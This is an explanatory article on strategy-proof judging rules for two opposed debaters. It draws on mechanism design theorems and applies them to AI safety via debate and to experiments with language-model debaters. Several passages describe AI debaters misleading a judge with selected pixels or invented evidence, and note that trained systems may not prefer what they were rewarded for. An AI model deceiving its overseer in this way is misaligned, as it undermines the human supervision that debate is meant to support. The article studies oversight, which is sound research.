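# Strategy-proof judging rules for two debaters with opposed preferences

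## Two debaters, one judge and a choice between two answers

A judging rule is a procedure, announced in advance by a judge, for turning what two debaters submit into a verdict. The rule is strategy-proof if a debater never gains by misstating which verdict it prefers. Designing a judging rule is hard when the debaters know more than the judge and want opposite verdicts. Courts and purchasing departments have long faced this problem. Since 2018 it has also been a problem in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, because one proposal for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors is to have two of them argue in front of a person. The tools for studying judging rules come largely from mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for the rules of a game that would produce it.

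### AI debate as first proposed

A person can train an AI system by demonstrating a task or, where that is too hard, by approving or rejecting what the system does. Some answers are too hard even to approve or reject, because their flaws are too subtle for the person to find. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei of the AI company OpenAI proposed having a second system find those flaws.

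Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system is rewarded for winning and learns to raise its probability of doing so, usually through self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind. The judge follows a single line of argument, which the debaters chose as each looked for the weakest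 point in the other's case, and does not survey everything one could say about the two places.

A mathematical example shows the saving more clearly. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number x. The judge cannot count them, but can ask Alice for the count up to x/2, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob names a half he says is false, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. If x is 2 to the power of 100, this takes about a hundred rounds. The judge does some subtraction and one primality test, and Alice is safe only if she gives the true total at the start.

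The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. Their own first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both declared their digits and then took turns revealing pixels, six in all. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest side won 88.9% of the debates. When the liar did not have to declare its digit beforehand, the honest side won 74.4%. Both programs searched for moves with full access to the judge, so these figures reflect close to the best possible play against a simple, fixed judge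 and don't show how people would do.

OpenAI's plain-language announcement *AI safety via debate* (2018) warns that self-play is not guaranteed to lead to best play or correct statements. By 2024, researchers were using self-play to train language models to win debates, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Earlier experiments had given conflicting results on whether debate helps the judge.

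### Where the opposed preferences come from

Some debaters already care about the result. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, give the example of two vendors bidding for the same contract. The parties to a lawsuit also have their own stake in the outcome. Heckett and Conitzer observe that people also often set up debates between parties who had no stake in either side until someone assigned them one. AI debate is of this kind, because the designer creates the debaters' preferences. Exactly one debater wins, so their probabilities of winning add up to one, and whatever raises one lowers the other. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game.

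In the 2018 version, however, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage over legal argument, since nobody has to play an adversary who is rewarded for fooling the judge. The reward therefore gives the debaters opposed preferences about who wins, but their preferences over the verdict, A or B, are opposed only if they defend different answers. A designer can ensure this by assigning the sides, as in the digit experiment.

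How much the judge has to find out also depends on where the debaters' preferences come from. With two verdicts, and leaving indifference aside, a debater's ranking (its order of preference over the possible verdicts) is either A over B or B over A. A judge who assigned the sides, and whose debaters want only their reward, knows both rankings before anyone speaks. A buyer has to guess, because a vendor might hope to lose a contract it can no longer fulfil. A judge may also have to guess the rankings of trained AI systems, even after assigning their sides, because a system may not end up preferring what it was rewarded for.

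### Three things a debater can misreport

A debater can misstate its ranking, misstate its belief about the state (the fact the judge wants to learn, here which of A and B is correct), or present a misleading selection of its evidence. The classical theory of strategy-proofness concerns the ranking.

That theory was made for problems in which the designer wants to learn people's preferences. A voter whose favourite has no chance may put her second choice first, and a household may play down its interest in clean air to avoid paying for it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the best-known theorem in the 1970s. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written for that year's prize in economics, summarizes it as showing that the only rule that works in dominant strategies in quite general settings is dictatorship, where one pre-selected participant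 always gets his favourite outcome. The theorem needs at least three possible outcomes, so it does not apply to a choice between A and B.

The escape helps less than it seems to, because the judge of a debate wants to learn the state, meaning which answer is correct. A debater rewarded for verdict A prefers A whether or not A is correct, so an honest report of that preference gives the judge no information about the answer. Asking about the state directly can fail too, as the economist Maskin (2007) shows with an example in his prize lecture, *Mechanism Design*. Two consumers of energy, Alice and Bob, know which of two states of the world holds, but the energy authority does not. The authority wants to choose oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. It asks both of them for the state and flips a coin if their reports differ. Alice prefers gas in either state, so she always reports state 2, and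 Bob prefers oil in either state, so he always reports state 1. The authority therefore flips its coin every time and is right half the time.

Evidence differs from a debater's report because a debater cannot make it up. Neither program in the digit experiment could invent a pixel, though each could choose which ones to show. In one game that OpenAI describes, the liar revealed pixels along the bottom curve of a 5 to make it look like a 6, and the honest side replied with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none. A debater can also withhold evidence that hurts its case. Heckett and Conitzer point to research on formal argumentation in which such withholding is the manipulation that the designer worries about. Even so, a biased selection of true pixels gave the judge some information, which Alice's and Bob's reports about the state did not. Irving and colleagues give the limiting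 case of a coin that is never revealed, where nobody can usefully debate whether it landed heads or tails.

### A running example and its vocabulary

Suppose that answer A is correct with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. The judge knows these probabilities and nothing else about the question. Debater 1 is rewarded if the verdict is A, debater 2 if the verdict is B, and both know which answer is correct. A judge who ignores the debaters and picks A is wrong 30% of the time, so a judging rule has to be wrong less often than that to improve on ignoring them.

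The judge can easily do worse by listening to the debaters. If the judge copies the energy authority by asking both debaters which answer is correct and tossing a coin when they disagree, debater 1 always says A, debater 2 always says B, and the judge errs 50% of the time.

The coin-toss procedure is a judging rule, meaning a function that maps what the debaters submit, together with anything the judge observes, to a verdict or to a probability of each verdict. Economists would call such a rule a mechanism. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system in which participants send messages and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages.

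Commitment is the judge's ability to bind itself to the rule it has announced. Suppose the judge announces that it will choose B unless debater 1 produces a certain document. Debater 1 doesn't produce it, but the judge still thinks A is more likely and chooses A anyway. This judge lacks commitment, and a debater who expects this will ignore the announcement. Heckett and Conitzer assume throughout that the judge can commit to any rule it likes, publicly and in advance, which is a demanding assumption for a human judge.

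A dominant strategy is a choice that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. Under the coin-toss rule, debater 1's dominant strategy is to say A. Saying A instead of B raises the probability of verdict A from 0 to 0.5 if debater 2 says B, and from 0.5 to 1 if debater 2 says A.

A rule is strategy-proof if reporting one's true ranking is a dominant strategy. For example, the judge could ask each debater which verdict it prefers, grant that verdict if they name the same one, and otherwise choose A. This rule is strategy-proof because neither debater can gain by lying about its preference. But when the debaters have opposed preferences, the verdict is always A, so the judge learns nothing about the state and is back at 30%.

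In a Nash equilibrium, each debater's strategy is a best reply to the other's, which is a weaker requirement than dominance. For example, each debater might secretly choose heads or tails, with the judge picking A if the choices match and B if they don't. Neither debater then has a dominant strategy, because each one's best choice depends on the other's. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds.

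The value of a two-player game of pure conflict is the payoff each side can guarantee itself. In the same game, debater 1 can secure verdict A with probability 0.5 by choosing at random, whatever debater 2 does, and debater 2 can secure verdict B with probability 0.5 in the same way. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, rely on the standard result that every equilibrium of such a game gives the same expected payoff. Each debater's chance of winning in a given state is therefore the value of the game they play in that state, so a designer doesn't need to guess which equilibrium they will find.

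Implementation means designing a game in which every equilibrium gives the intended verdict in every case. One good equilibrium is not enough, because the game may also have bad ones that the participants might settle on. Maskin solves the energy authority's problem by replacing the question about the state with a small game in which coal and nuclear power are also possible outcomes. Its only equilibrium leads to oil in state 1 and to gas in state 2. The game works because Alice's and Bob's rankings of the four fuels change with the state. Debaters 1 and 2 rank A and B the same way whatever is true, so the judge has no such change to use.

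Error is the probability that the rule gives the wrong verdict when the debaters play optimally. In the running example:

error = 0.7 × (probability of verdict B when A is correct) + 0.3 × (probability of verdict A when B is correct)

Suppose that when B is correct, debater 2 has a 60% chance of holding a proof of B the judge can check, and that no one can prove a false answer. If the judge answers B when shown such a proof and A otherwise, the judge errs only when B is correct and debater 2 has no proof. This happens with probability 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%.

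Other definitions of error can change which rule looks best. Heckett and Conitzer weight each mistake by how much it harms the judge, which matters if wrongly saying A does more harm than wrongly saying B. Kovařík and Carey measure worst-case error by default. By that measure, "always say A" fails completely because B is sometimes correct, even if rarely.

### The designer's order of work

1. List the verdicts. Two is the simplest case, and a third can slip in unnoticed. Irving and colleagues, for instance, want the judge to reward a debater who argues successfully that the question cannot be settled. If "undecided" counts as a verdict, each debater has three things to rank, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem comes into play.

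2. Establish what is known of the rankings. A judge who assigned the sides may know them already. Otherwise they are private, and the rule has to work for every ranking a debater might plausibly hold.

3. Establish what the judge can check, and at what cost: a pixel, a quotation, one step of a calculation. In the running example this is where the fall from 30% to 12% came from.

4. Choose a rule, and make sure that the judge will be able to keep to it when the case in hand makes that awkward.

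5. Test it against debaters who play to win. A rule that does well when both happen to be candid has not faced the problem it is for. Compare its error with that of a judge who hears no one, which in the running example is 30%.

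## Rules that use only the debaters' stated rankings

At a minimum, a judge can ask each debater which verdict it wants. Suppose the judge uses only their answers to choose a verdict, and does so by a deterministic rule, meaning one that never uses chance. Such rules are few enough for a designer to check them all by hand.

### Sixteen rules, six of them strategy-proof

If we set indifference aside for now, each debater says either A or B, so the judge can receive four pairs of reports: both say A, both say B, or they disagree in one of two ways. A rule assigns one of two verdicts to each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules.

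To find the strategy-proof ones, take debater 1's point of view and hold debater 2's report fixed. All that matters to debater 1 now is which verdict follows if it says A and which follows if it says B. There are four possibilities:

- The verdict is A either way, so the report makes no difference.
- The verdict is B either way, and again the report makes no difference.
- Saying A brings A and saying B brings B. Debater 1 gets what it wants by telling the truth.
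- Saying A brings B and saying B brings A. Debater 1 gets what it wants only by lying.

A rule is strategy-proof exactly when neither debater ever faces this last, backwards choice, whatever the other reports. That is, when a debater changes its report from B to A, the verdict must never change from A to B. Voting theorists call this property monotonicity, meaning that more support for an answer never makes it lose. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) proves that every strategy-proof rule with a single winner is monotonic, however many options there are. With two verdicts, the converse also holds, by the argument above.

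There are six monotonic rules. If the verdict is A even when both debaters say B, adding support for A cannot change it, so the rule must be "always A". By the same reasoning, a rule that gives B even when both say A must be "always B". Every other monotonic rule follows the debaters when they agree and can assign either verdict to each of the two possible disagreements, which gives four more rules.

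| Rule | Both say A | 1 says A, 2 says B | 1 says B, 2 says A | Both say B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | A | A |
| A unless both say B | A | A | A | B |
| Follow debater 1 | A | A | B | B |
| Follow debater 2 | A | B | A | B |
| B unless both say A | A | B | B | B |
| Always B | B | B | B | B |

One of the ten rules that fail is "the opposite of whatever debater 1 says", which a judge might choose if they think debater 1 is a liar. It fails because debater 1 would name the verdict it does not want. Another is "A if the reports match, B if they differ". As in the heads-or-tails game, neither debater has a dominant strategy, so the judge would have to rely on equilibrium between their messages.

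The six rules are the two-voter case of a general result. Larsson and Svensson (2006), in *Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain*, proved that when a finite group votes between two options and nobody is indifferent, the strategy-proof rules under which either option can win are exactly those called voting by committees. The designer lists groups of voters, and A wins if the voters who prefer A form a listed group. The only requirement is that adding members to a listed group always produces another listed group. For instance, "Follow debater 1" lists debater 1 alone and the two debaters together, while "B unless both say A" lists only the pair. Basile, Rao and Rao (2024), in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives*, restate the theorem and extend it to groups of any size, adding the two constant rules.

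### What is left when the debaters disagree

Debaters with opposed preferences always disagree when they report truthfully, so only the two middle columns of the table matter. In those columns, "always A" gives the same verdicts as "A unless both say B", and "always B" gives the same verdicts as "B unless both say A". The six rules therefore behave in only four ways: they choose A, choose B, follow debater 1 or follow debater 2. A default rule gives one fixed verdict whenever the debaters disagree, and a dictatorial rule always follows the same debater's stated ranking.

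The choice narrows further if the judge knows what each debater wants. In the running example, debater 1 always wants A and debater 2 always wants B, so the judge always receives the same pair of reports. Obeying debater 1 therefore means always choosing A, which is wrong 30% of the time, and obeying debater 2 means always choosing B, which is wrong 70% of the time.

Hiding the rankings from the judge doesn't improve matters by itself. Let p be the probability that the verdict is A. If the debaters' rankings have nothing to do with which answer is correct, then p is the same in both states, and

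error = 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p = 0.7 − 0.4p

The judge's error rate is lowest when p = 1, where the judge always chooses A and errs 30% of the time. If the judge follows a debater who is equally likely to want either verdict, p = 0.5 and the judge errs 50% of the time. The debaters' reports could lower the error rate only if their preferences were correlated with the correct verdict.

### Fairness to the debaters and to the answers

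Default rules favour one answer, and dictatorial rules favour one debater. A designer might want to avoid both kinds of favouritism. In voting theory, a rule is anonymous if it treats the debaters alike, so that the verdict stays the same when they swap reports. A rule is neutral if it treats the answers alike, so that the verdict switches when A and B are swapped in every report.

No deterministic rule for two debaters and two verdicts is both anonymous and neutral. Suppose debater 1 says A, debater 2 says B, and the verdict is A. If the debaters swap reports, anonymity requires the verdict to remain A. But the swap also turns every A into a B and every B into an A, so neutrality requires the verdict to become B. Starting from a verdict of B leads to the same contradiction. *Voting with Ties* (Brandt, Saile and Stricker, 2018) uses this example to explain why voting theorists object to requiring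 a rule to always pick a single winner from the preferences alone.

The proof does not assume that a rule is strategy-proof, so it covers all sixteen rules. Eight of them are anonymous. Four are neutral, and none of those four is anonymous, because each either always follows one particular debater or always does the opposite of what that debater says.

A random rule can be both anonymous and neutral. Let p now be the probability of verdict A when debater 1 says A and debater 2 says B. If they swap reports, the probability of A is still p by anonymity, and it is 1 − p by neutrality. So p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.5, and the judge has to toss a fair coin whenever the debaters disagree. If the judge also grants any verdict the debaters agree on, this is the coin-toss rule of the running example, where it is a dominant strategy for each debater to name the verdict they want.

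The coin's error is 50%, 20 percentage points higher than the 30% of "always A", because neutrality prevents the judge from using the knowledge that A is more often correct. Whether the extra error is acceptable depends on what the judge knows. Grossi remarks of such requirements in general that none is beyond question, and neutrality is a strange requirement for a judge with good reason to favour one answer. A judge with no idea how often A is correct might care more about the worst case. "Always A" is wrong every time B is correct, whereas the coin is wrong half the time in either state, and no other choice of p has a lower worst-case error.

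No other random rule brings the judge's error below 30%. Every strategy-proof random rule here is equivalent to picking one of the six deterministic rules at random. The judge can draw a number between 0 and 1 before hearing the debaters, then choose A if that number is below the probability of A that the random rule assigns to their reports. For any given number, this is a deterministic rule, and it is monotonic because more reports of A never lower the probability of A. In the coin-flip rule, a number below 0.5 yields "A unless both say B", and a higher one yields "B unless both say A". Gaurav, Picot and Sen (2017), in *The decomposition of strategy-proof random social choice functions on dichotomous domains*, report the same kind of decomposition for efficient rules over any number of options, whenever voters have strict preferences. The error of a lottery over rules is the average of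 their errors, so it cannot be lower than that of the best rule in the lottery.

### A judge with information of its own

Suppose the judge can run a test that points to the correct answer 80% of the time, whichever answer that is. The judge ignores both debaters and follows the test:

error = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.2

This rule errs 20% of the time, less than any rule that uses only the reports. The judge ignores what the debaters report, so neither can affect the verdict or gain by lying. That makes the rule strategy-proof, since strategy-proofness requires only that lying brings no gain, but the rule also gives the debaters no reason to tell the truth.

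Adding the reports back would not help. Even if the judge used a different one of the six rules for each test result, each rule would give a fixed verdict, because debater 1 always says A and debater 2 always says B. The judge can therefore do no better than pick the likelier answer after each result. When the test points to A, the probability that A is correct is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%. When it points to B, the probability that B is correct is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. Following the test is therefore best in both cases and gives the lowest possible error rate, 20%. If the test were less than 70% accurate, the judge would do better to ignore it as well and always choose A.

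Counting the judge's test as a third vote also leads to the same rule. Anonymity and neutrality conflict because the number of voters is even. For an odd number of voters choosing between two options, Grossi derives from a 1952 theorem by Kenneth May that majority voting is the only anonymous, neutral and strategy-proof rule that always produces a single winner. With the test as the third vote, the debaters' votes cancel out and the test decides, without favouring either debater or either answer and without a coin toss.

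All this assumes that the debaters cannot influence the test. They can influence a judge who forms an impression while listening to them. In the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, for example, the debaters chose every pixel the judge saw, so they could manipulate the verdict even under a rule that disregarded their stated preferences.

### Three or more verdicts

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem becomes relevant once "undecided" joins A and B as a possible verdict. It covers rules that always produce one verdict and under which every verdict can occur. If there are three or more verdicts and every participant can have any ranking of them, such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial. So no non-dictatorial rule like "A unless both say B" is strategy-proof here if all three verdicts can occur.

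The theorem requires truth-telling to be best for every pair of rankings that the two debaters could submit. Three verdicts can be ranked in six ways, which gives 36 pairs, and only six of these are exact reverses of each other. The standard proofs rely on the other 30. In one step of Grossi's proof, everyone ranks the same two verdicts above the rest and disagrees only about which of the two comes first. With three verdicts, both debaters would then rank the same one last, which opposed debaters never do because each debater's last choice is the other's favourite.

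So the theorem alone does not settle what is possible for opposed debaters. When fewer combinations of rankings can occur, non-dictatorial strategy-proof rules may or may not exist (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010, *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*). Roy et al. mention the extreme case in which each participant has only one possible ranking. Every rule is then trivially strategy-proof, because nobody has anything to misreport. A judge is in this position if it assigned the sides and can rely on the debaters to want what it rewards.

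A judge can make truth-telling the best strategy without making either debater a dictator if both are known to prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing, even if the judge doesn't know which answer each favours. Each debater then ranks the verdicts either A, undecided, B or B, undecided, A. The judge asks each debater which answer they favour, gives that verdict if they agree, and otherwise declares the question undecided. Suppose debater 1 wants A. If debater 2 says B, debater 1 gets "undecided" by telling the truth and B by lying. If debater 2 says A, debater 1 gets A by telling the truth and "undecided" by lying. Telling the truth is best either way, and all three verdicts can occur. But opposed debaters will always produce "undecided", so the judge learns nothing about the answer.

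Opposed preferences alone are not enough to escape the theorem. Suppose each debater might hold any of the six rankings, and the judge requires truth-telling to be best whatever the other debater reports, including reports that an opposed opponent would never honestly make. The requirement then covers all 36 pairs of rankings, and only dictatorial rules meet it. To avoid dictatorial rules, the designer has to restrict the rankings each debater could hold, as in the example, or require something weaker than dominance, such as that truth-telling be the best reply to a truthful opponent.

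### Debaters who may be indifferent

A debater, such as the vendor who can no longer fulfil the contract, may not care which verdict it gets. *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives* (Lahiri and Pramanik, 2017) suggests reading abstention in an election as indifference. If debaters can report "indifferent", there are nine possible pairs of reports and 2⁹ = 512 deterministic rules.

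The earlier argument still works with a small change. If a debater's report affects the outcome, reporting A must lead to A and reporting B must lead to B. Reporting "indifferent" may lead to either, because a debater who is indifferent has nothing to gain. We can count the rules by finding, for each of debater 2's three reports, how many of debater 1's three reports lead to A. This number, from 0 to 3, must not fall as debater 2's report moves from B to indifferent to A. Exactly 20 sequences of three numbers satisfy this, so 20 of the 512 rules are strategy-proof. When one debater reports A and the other reports B, these 20 rules produce the same four behaviours as before, so a judge of strictly opposed debaters gains nothing from the additional rules.

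Any rule in the table above that can produce both verdicts grants the one the debaters agree on. Lahiri and Pramanik show that the natural extension of this property fails when debaters can be indifferent. A strategy-proof rule that can produce both verdicts can still deny a verdict that one debater prefers and the other does not oppose. For example, the rule "A if debater 1 prefers A or is indifferent, otherwise B" is strategy-proof, but if debater 1 is indifferent and debater 2 wants B, the verdict is A, which neither debater wanted. Economists call a rule efficient if it always grants a verdict that one debater prefers and the other does not oppose. Eight of the 20 rules are efficient, because there are four ways to handle disagreements and two possible verdicts when both debaters are indifferent.

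Larsson and Svensson characterised the efficient rules for a group of any finite size and called them voting by extended committees. The designer specifies a separate list of winning groups for each possible set of voters who are not indifferent, and a tie-breaking verdict in case everyone is indifferent. The lists must also satisfy consistency conditions that link them. One such rule follows debater 1's preference, or debater 2's if debater 1 is indifferent, and gives a fixed verdict if both are indifferent.

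Barberà and colleagues dropped the efficiency requirement and found two properties that are jointly necessary and sufficient for a rule with two possible verdicts to be strategy-proof. The verdict must depend only on how each participant compares A with B, and more support for a verdict must never hurt it. Both conditions apply only when anyone who stays indifferent keeps the rest of its reported ranking unchanged. Barberà and colleagues also showed that participants can manipulate some of these rules by cooperating. If a dictator is indifferent and the rule then gives A by default, the dictator can claim to prefer B as a favour to someone who does. Strictly opposed debaters have no reason to do each other such favours, since whatever helps one hurts the other. If one of two debaters may be indifferent, an efficient rule makes such favours unnecessary, because the debater who cares already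 gets the verdict it prefers.

The proviso about the rest of the ranking matters because a verdict can depend on how a debater ranks an outcome the judge will never choose. Suppose the judge asks for full rankings of A, B and "undecided", but will only ever choose A or B. One rule, adapted from an example by Basile and colleagues, gives verdict B if debater 1 prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them and ranks "undecided" above both. Otherwise the verdict is A. Neither debater can gain by lying, but when debater 1 is indifferent between A and B, the verdict depends on where it ranks "undecided". This can happen only if indifference is allowed. *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference* (Basile, Rao and Rao, 2020) notes that under strict rankings the simple committee rule covers every case with two possible verdicts, however many other options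 the participants rank.

For the general case, the same 2020 paper describes every such rule as an ordered series of extended committees. The first committee that is not indifferent determines the verdict, and a fixed verdict applies if all of them are indifferent. The order is needed to specify who decides in place of participants who are indifferent. In 2024, Basile and colleagues replaced the series with a short list of minimal patterns of support for A, for cases where the group and the set of options are finite. The verdict is A if the reports support A at least as strongly as some pattern on the list, and B otherwise. This form is easier to audit because a checker can compare the reports with the list instead of working through every possible combination of rankings.

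## Rules that rely on equilibrium between the debaters' messages

Strategy-proofness is so demanding that, with two verdicts and no indifference, only six deterministic rules satisfy it. A judge could instead let the debaters say anything over any number of rounds, announce in advance how the verdict will depend on the transcript, and require only that the verdict be right in a Nash equilibrium. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom 2002) surveys the work of economists who took this approach after the search for dominant strategies had produced mostly impossibility theorems. The weaker requirement helped in many economic problems, but it does not help a judge whose two debaters always want opposite verdicts and can only make statements.

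### Copying one's play from the other state

Suppose debater 1 wants A and debater 2 wants B in both states, and both know which answer is correct. They can only use cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly affect either debater's payoff and that the judge cannot check. A strategy is a debater's complete plan, including how to reply to anything the other might say, so the argument below covers a ten-round debate as well as a single pair of statements. The judge's rule turns each pair of strategies into a probability of verdict A.

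Let a be the equilibrium probability of verdict A when A is correct, and b the equilibrium probability of verdict A when B is correct. The judge wants a to be high and b to be low. In a crossed debate, debater 1 argues as it does when A is correct, and debater 2 argues as it does when B is correct. Let c be the probability that this debate ends in verdict A.

- If A is in fact correct, debater 1 is playing its equilibrium strategy and debater 2 has departed from its own. Departing from an equilibrium cannot help the debater who does it, so verdict A is at least as likely as before, and a ≤ c.
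- If B is in fact correct, debater 1 is the one who has departed. Verdict A is then no more likely than before, and c ≤ b.

The crossed debate runs the same way in both states, and the judge sees only the debate, so c is the same in both states. Therefore a ≤ c ≤ b, and verdict A is no more likely when it is right than when it is wrong. Crossing the strategies the other way gives b ≤ a by the same steps, so a = b.

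If debater 1 had a speech that won more often when A was correct, it would give the same speech when B was correct. The debaters play the same game of pure conflict in both states, so the game has the same value in both. As with rules that use only the stated rankings, the error cannot fall below 30%, no matter how elaborate the debate is.

Whether the judge can commit to a rule makes no difference here. A judge who cannot commit still responds to each transcript in some way, and the debaters can anticipate that response. The judge also responds identically in both states because it cannot tell the states apart.

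A variant of the argument covers a judge with its own test, such as the 80% test of the previous section. The crossed debate may now end differently in the two states, because the test results differ. Compared with the real debate, it is still at least as likely to end in a verdict for A when A is correct, and no more likely when B is correct, so it is at least as accurate in each state. But neither side's conduct in the crossed debate depends on the truth, so the judge could write both parts itself. The judge can therefore do at least as well by running the test alone as by listening to the debaters, and the error stays at 20% or more.

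The argument works only if both debaters know the answer. Suppose instead that each debater privately sees a fair coin, and that A is correct exactly when the two coins match. The judge asks each debater what its coin shows and chooses A if the reports match. Neither debater can work out the answer from its own coin, and each expects an even chance of winning whatever it reports. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, in which case the judge is always right. But there is another equilibrium in which only debater 1 lies, always reporting the opposite of what it saw, and the judge is always wrong.

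The argument also needs every message to be available in both states, which is why evidence that the judge can check defeats it.

### A theorem and an experiment about language models

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, reach a related conclusion for debates between language models. In their model, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, each trying to raise the probability that the judge sides with it. The judge weighs the debaters' initial answers and reasons, then adds a bounded amount of evidence for each message, based on how much likelier that message is under one answer than the other. They prove that the judge's error is the same as with no debate if the debaters settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the judge.

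The proof has two halves. The first is that the judge can always ignore the debate, so its error need not rise. The second relies on what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information about the truth. The proof goes directly from the premise that unlimited debaters will argue as usefully as they can for their side to the conclusion that their messages are independent of the answer. The copying argument supplies the missing steps when both debaters know the answer and can send the same messages in either state. Under those conditions, no equilibrium does better than babbling, so the result is no longer restricted to the worst equilibrium.

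This affects how to interpret two experiments, by Khan et al. and Kenton et al., in which competitive debate did help the judge. Chen and colleagues cite both and suggest that the debaters reached an informative equilibrium. With fully informed, strictly opposed debaters and pure cheap talk, no equilibrium can reduce the judge's error, so something in those experiments must have departed from these assumptions. One likely departure, which Chen and colleagues mention, is that language models tend to be more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer, as Khan et al. found. A debater that argues less well for a false answer cannot fully imitate how it would argue if that answer were true.

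Their own experiment used RealMistake, a set of language-model responses in which the task is to say whether a response contains an error. The responses came from three kinds of work: writing a mathematics problem to a specification, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. The score, called F2, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of real errors found with the share of alarms that were justified, giving more weight to the errors found. Debater 1's model also served as the judge. These are the average scores on responses by GPT-4:

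| Debater 1 and judge | Debater 2 | Better model alone | Competitive debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 84.7 |

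Competitive debate scored between 2 and 57 points lower than the better model working alone in all six pairings. These losses are larger than the theorem predicts, because a judge who weighed the messages correctly would never do worse than one who ignored them. Chen and colleagues say the judges were persuaded by invented evidence and overconfident claims. Replacing the judge changed the competitive score by almost 23 points.

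The last column comes from a protocol that asks the debaters to fill gaps in each other's evidence and to concede good points. In ten repeated runs on four of the pairings, it beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points. However, the protocols differed in more than incentives. The collaborative protocol also checked quotations for exact matches, and it skipped the debate whenever the two models' first answers agreed, while the competitive debaters had to argue over every item. Allowing competitive debaters the same shortcut raised their scores, but they still scored lower in every pairing. The models were also following prompts and had not been trained to win. A vendor with a contract at stake has no reason to obey a request to collaborate, and neither does a system that really prefers one verdict.

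### Maskin monotonicity

A judge might try to change the debaters' incentives by threatening them both. Suppose it asks each debater which answer is correct, adopts the answer if they agree, and otherwise voids the debate, giving neither a reward and perhaps penalizing both. The debaters' interests are no longer exactly opposed, since both would rather lose the verdict than have the debate voided. The copying argument no longer applies, and truth-telling can be an equilibrium. If debater 1 will truthfully say that B is correct, debater 2 does best to say so too, and vice versa.

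But both debaters saying A regardless of the truth is also an equilibrium, as is both saying B. The judge cannot steer them to the honest equilibrium. Implementation requires eliminating the others, and a theorem by Maskin shows that this is impossible while the debaters' rankings stay fixed.

The theorem concerns a property now called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose a rule prescribes some outcome in one case, where a case consists of the state and the debaters' rankings. Now let the case change in such a way that this outcome does not fall below any other outcome that it previously matched or beat, in either debater's ranking. The rule must then still prescribe it. Maskin proved that every rule that a judge can implement in Nash equilibrium has this property, and the proof, as Maskin and Sjostrom give it, is short:

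1. In the original case, some equilibrium of the judge's game produces the prescribed outcome.
2. Each debater could reach certain other outcomes by changing its own strategy. It likes none of them better, or it would have changed.
3. In the new case the prescribed outcome has not fallen, so each debater still likes none of those alternatives better.
4. The same strategies are therefore still an equilibrium, and they still produce the same outcome. If every equilibrium gives the prescribed outcome, this one must be prescribed in the new case too.

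In the running example, both debaters rank the outcomes the same way whichever state holds, even if a void debate is added at the bottom of both rankings. If the rule prescribes a verdict when A is correct, it must therefore also prescribe that verdict when B is correct. The judge can implement "always A" or "always B", but no rule whose verdict depends on the truth.

Game theorists have stricter definitions of equilibrium that discard some Nash equilibria as implausible. With these, a designer can implement many rules that lack Maskin monotonicity, but they do not help this judge either. Maskin and Sjostrom note that a rule can prescribe different outcomes in two cases only if someone's ranking of the outcomes differs between them. A judge who wants to copy the energy authority's game therefore has to find outcomes that the debaters rank differently depending on which answer is correct.

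### When the rankings vary

If each debater may want either A or B and the judge doesn't know which, there are four possible cases, and the judge wants the verdict to depend on what the debaters want. With two verdicts, Maskin monotonicity is equivalent to the simpler monotonicity condition that only the six strategy-proof rules satisfy, so relying on equilibrium adds no deterministic rules to those six.

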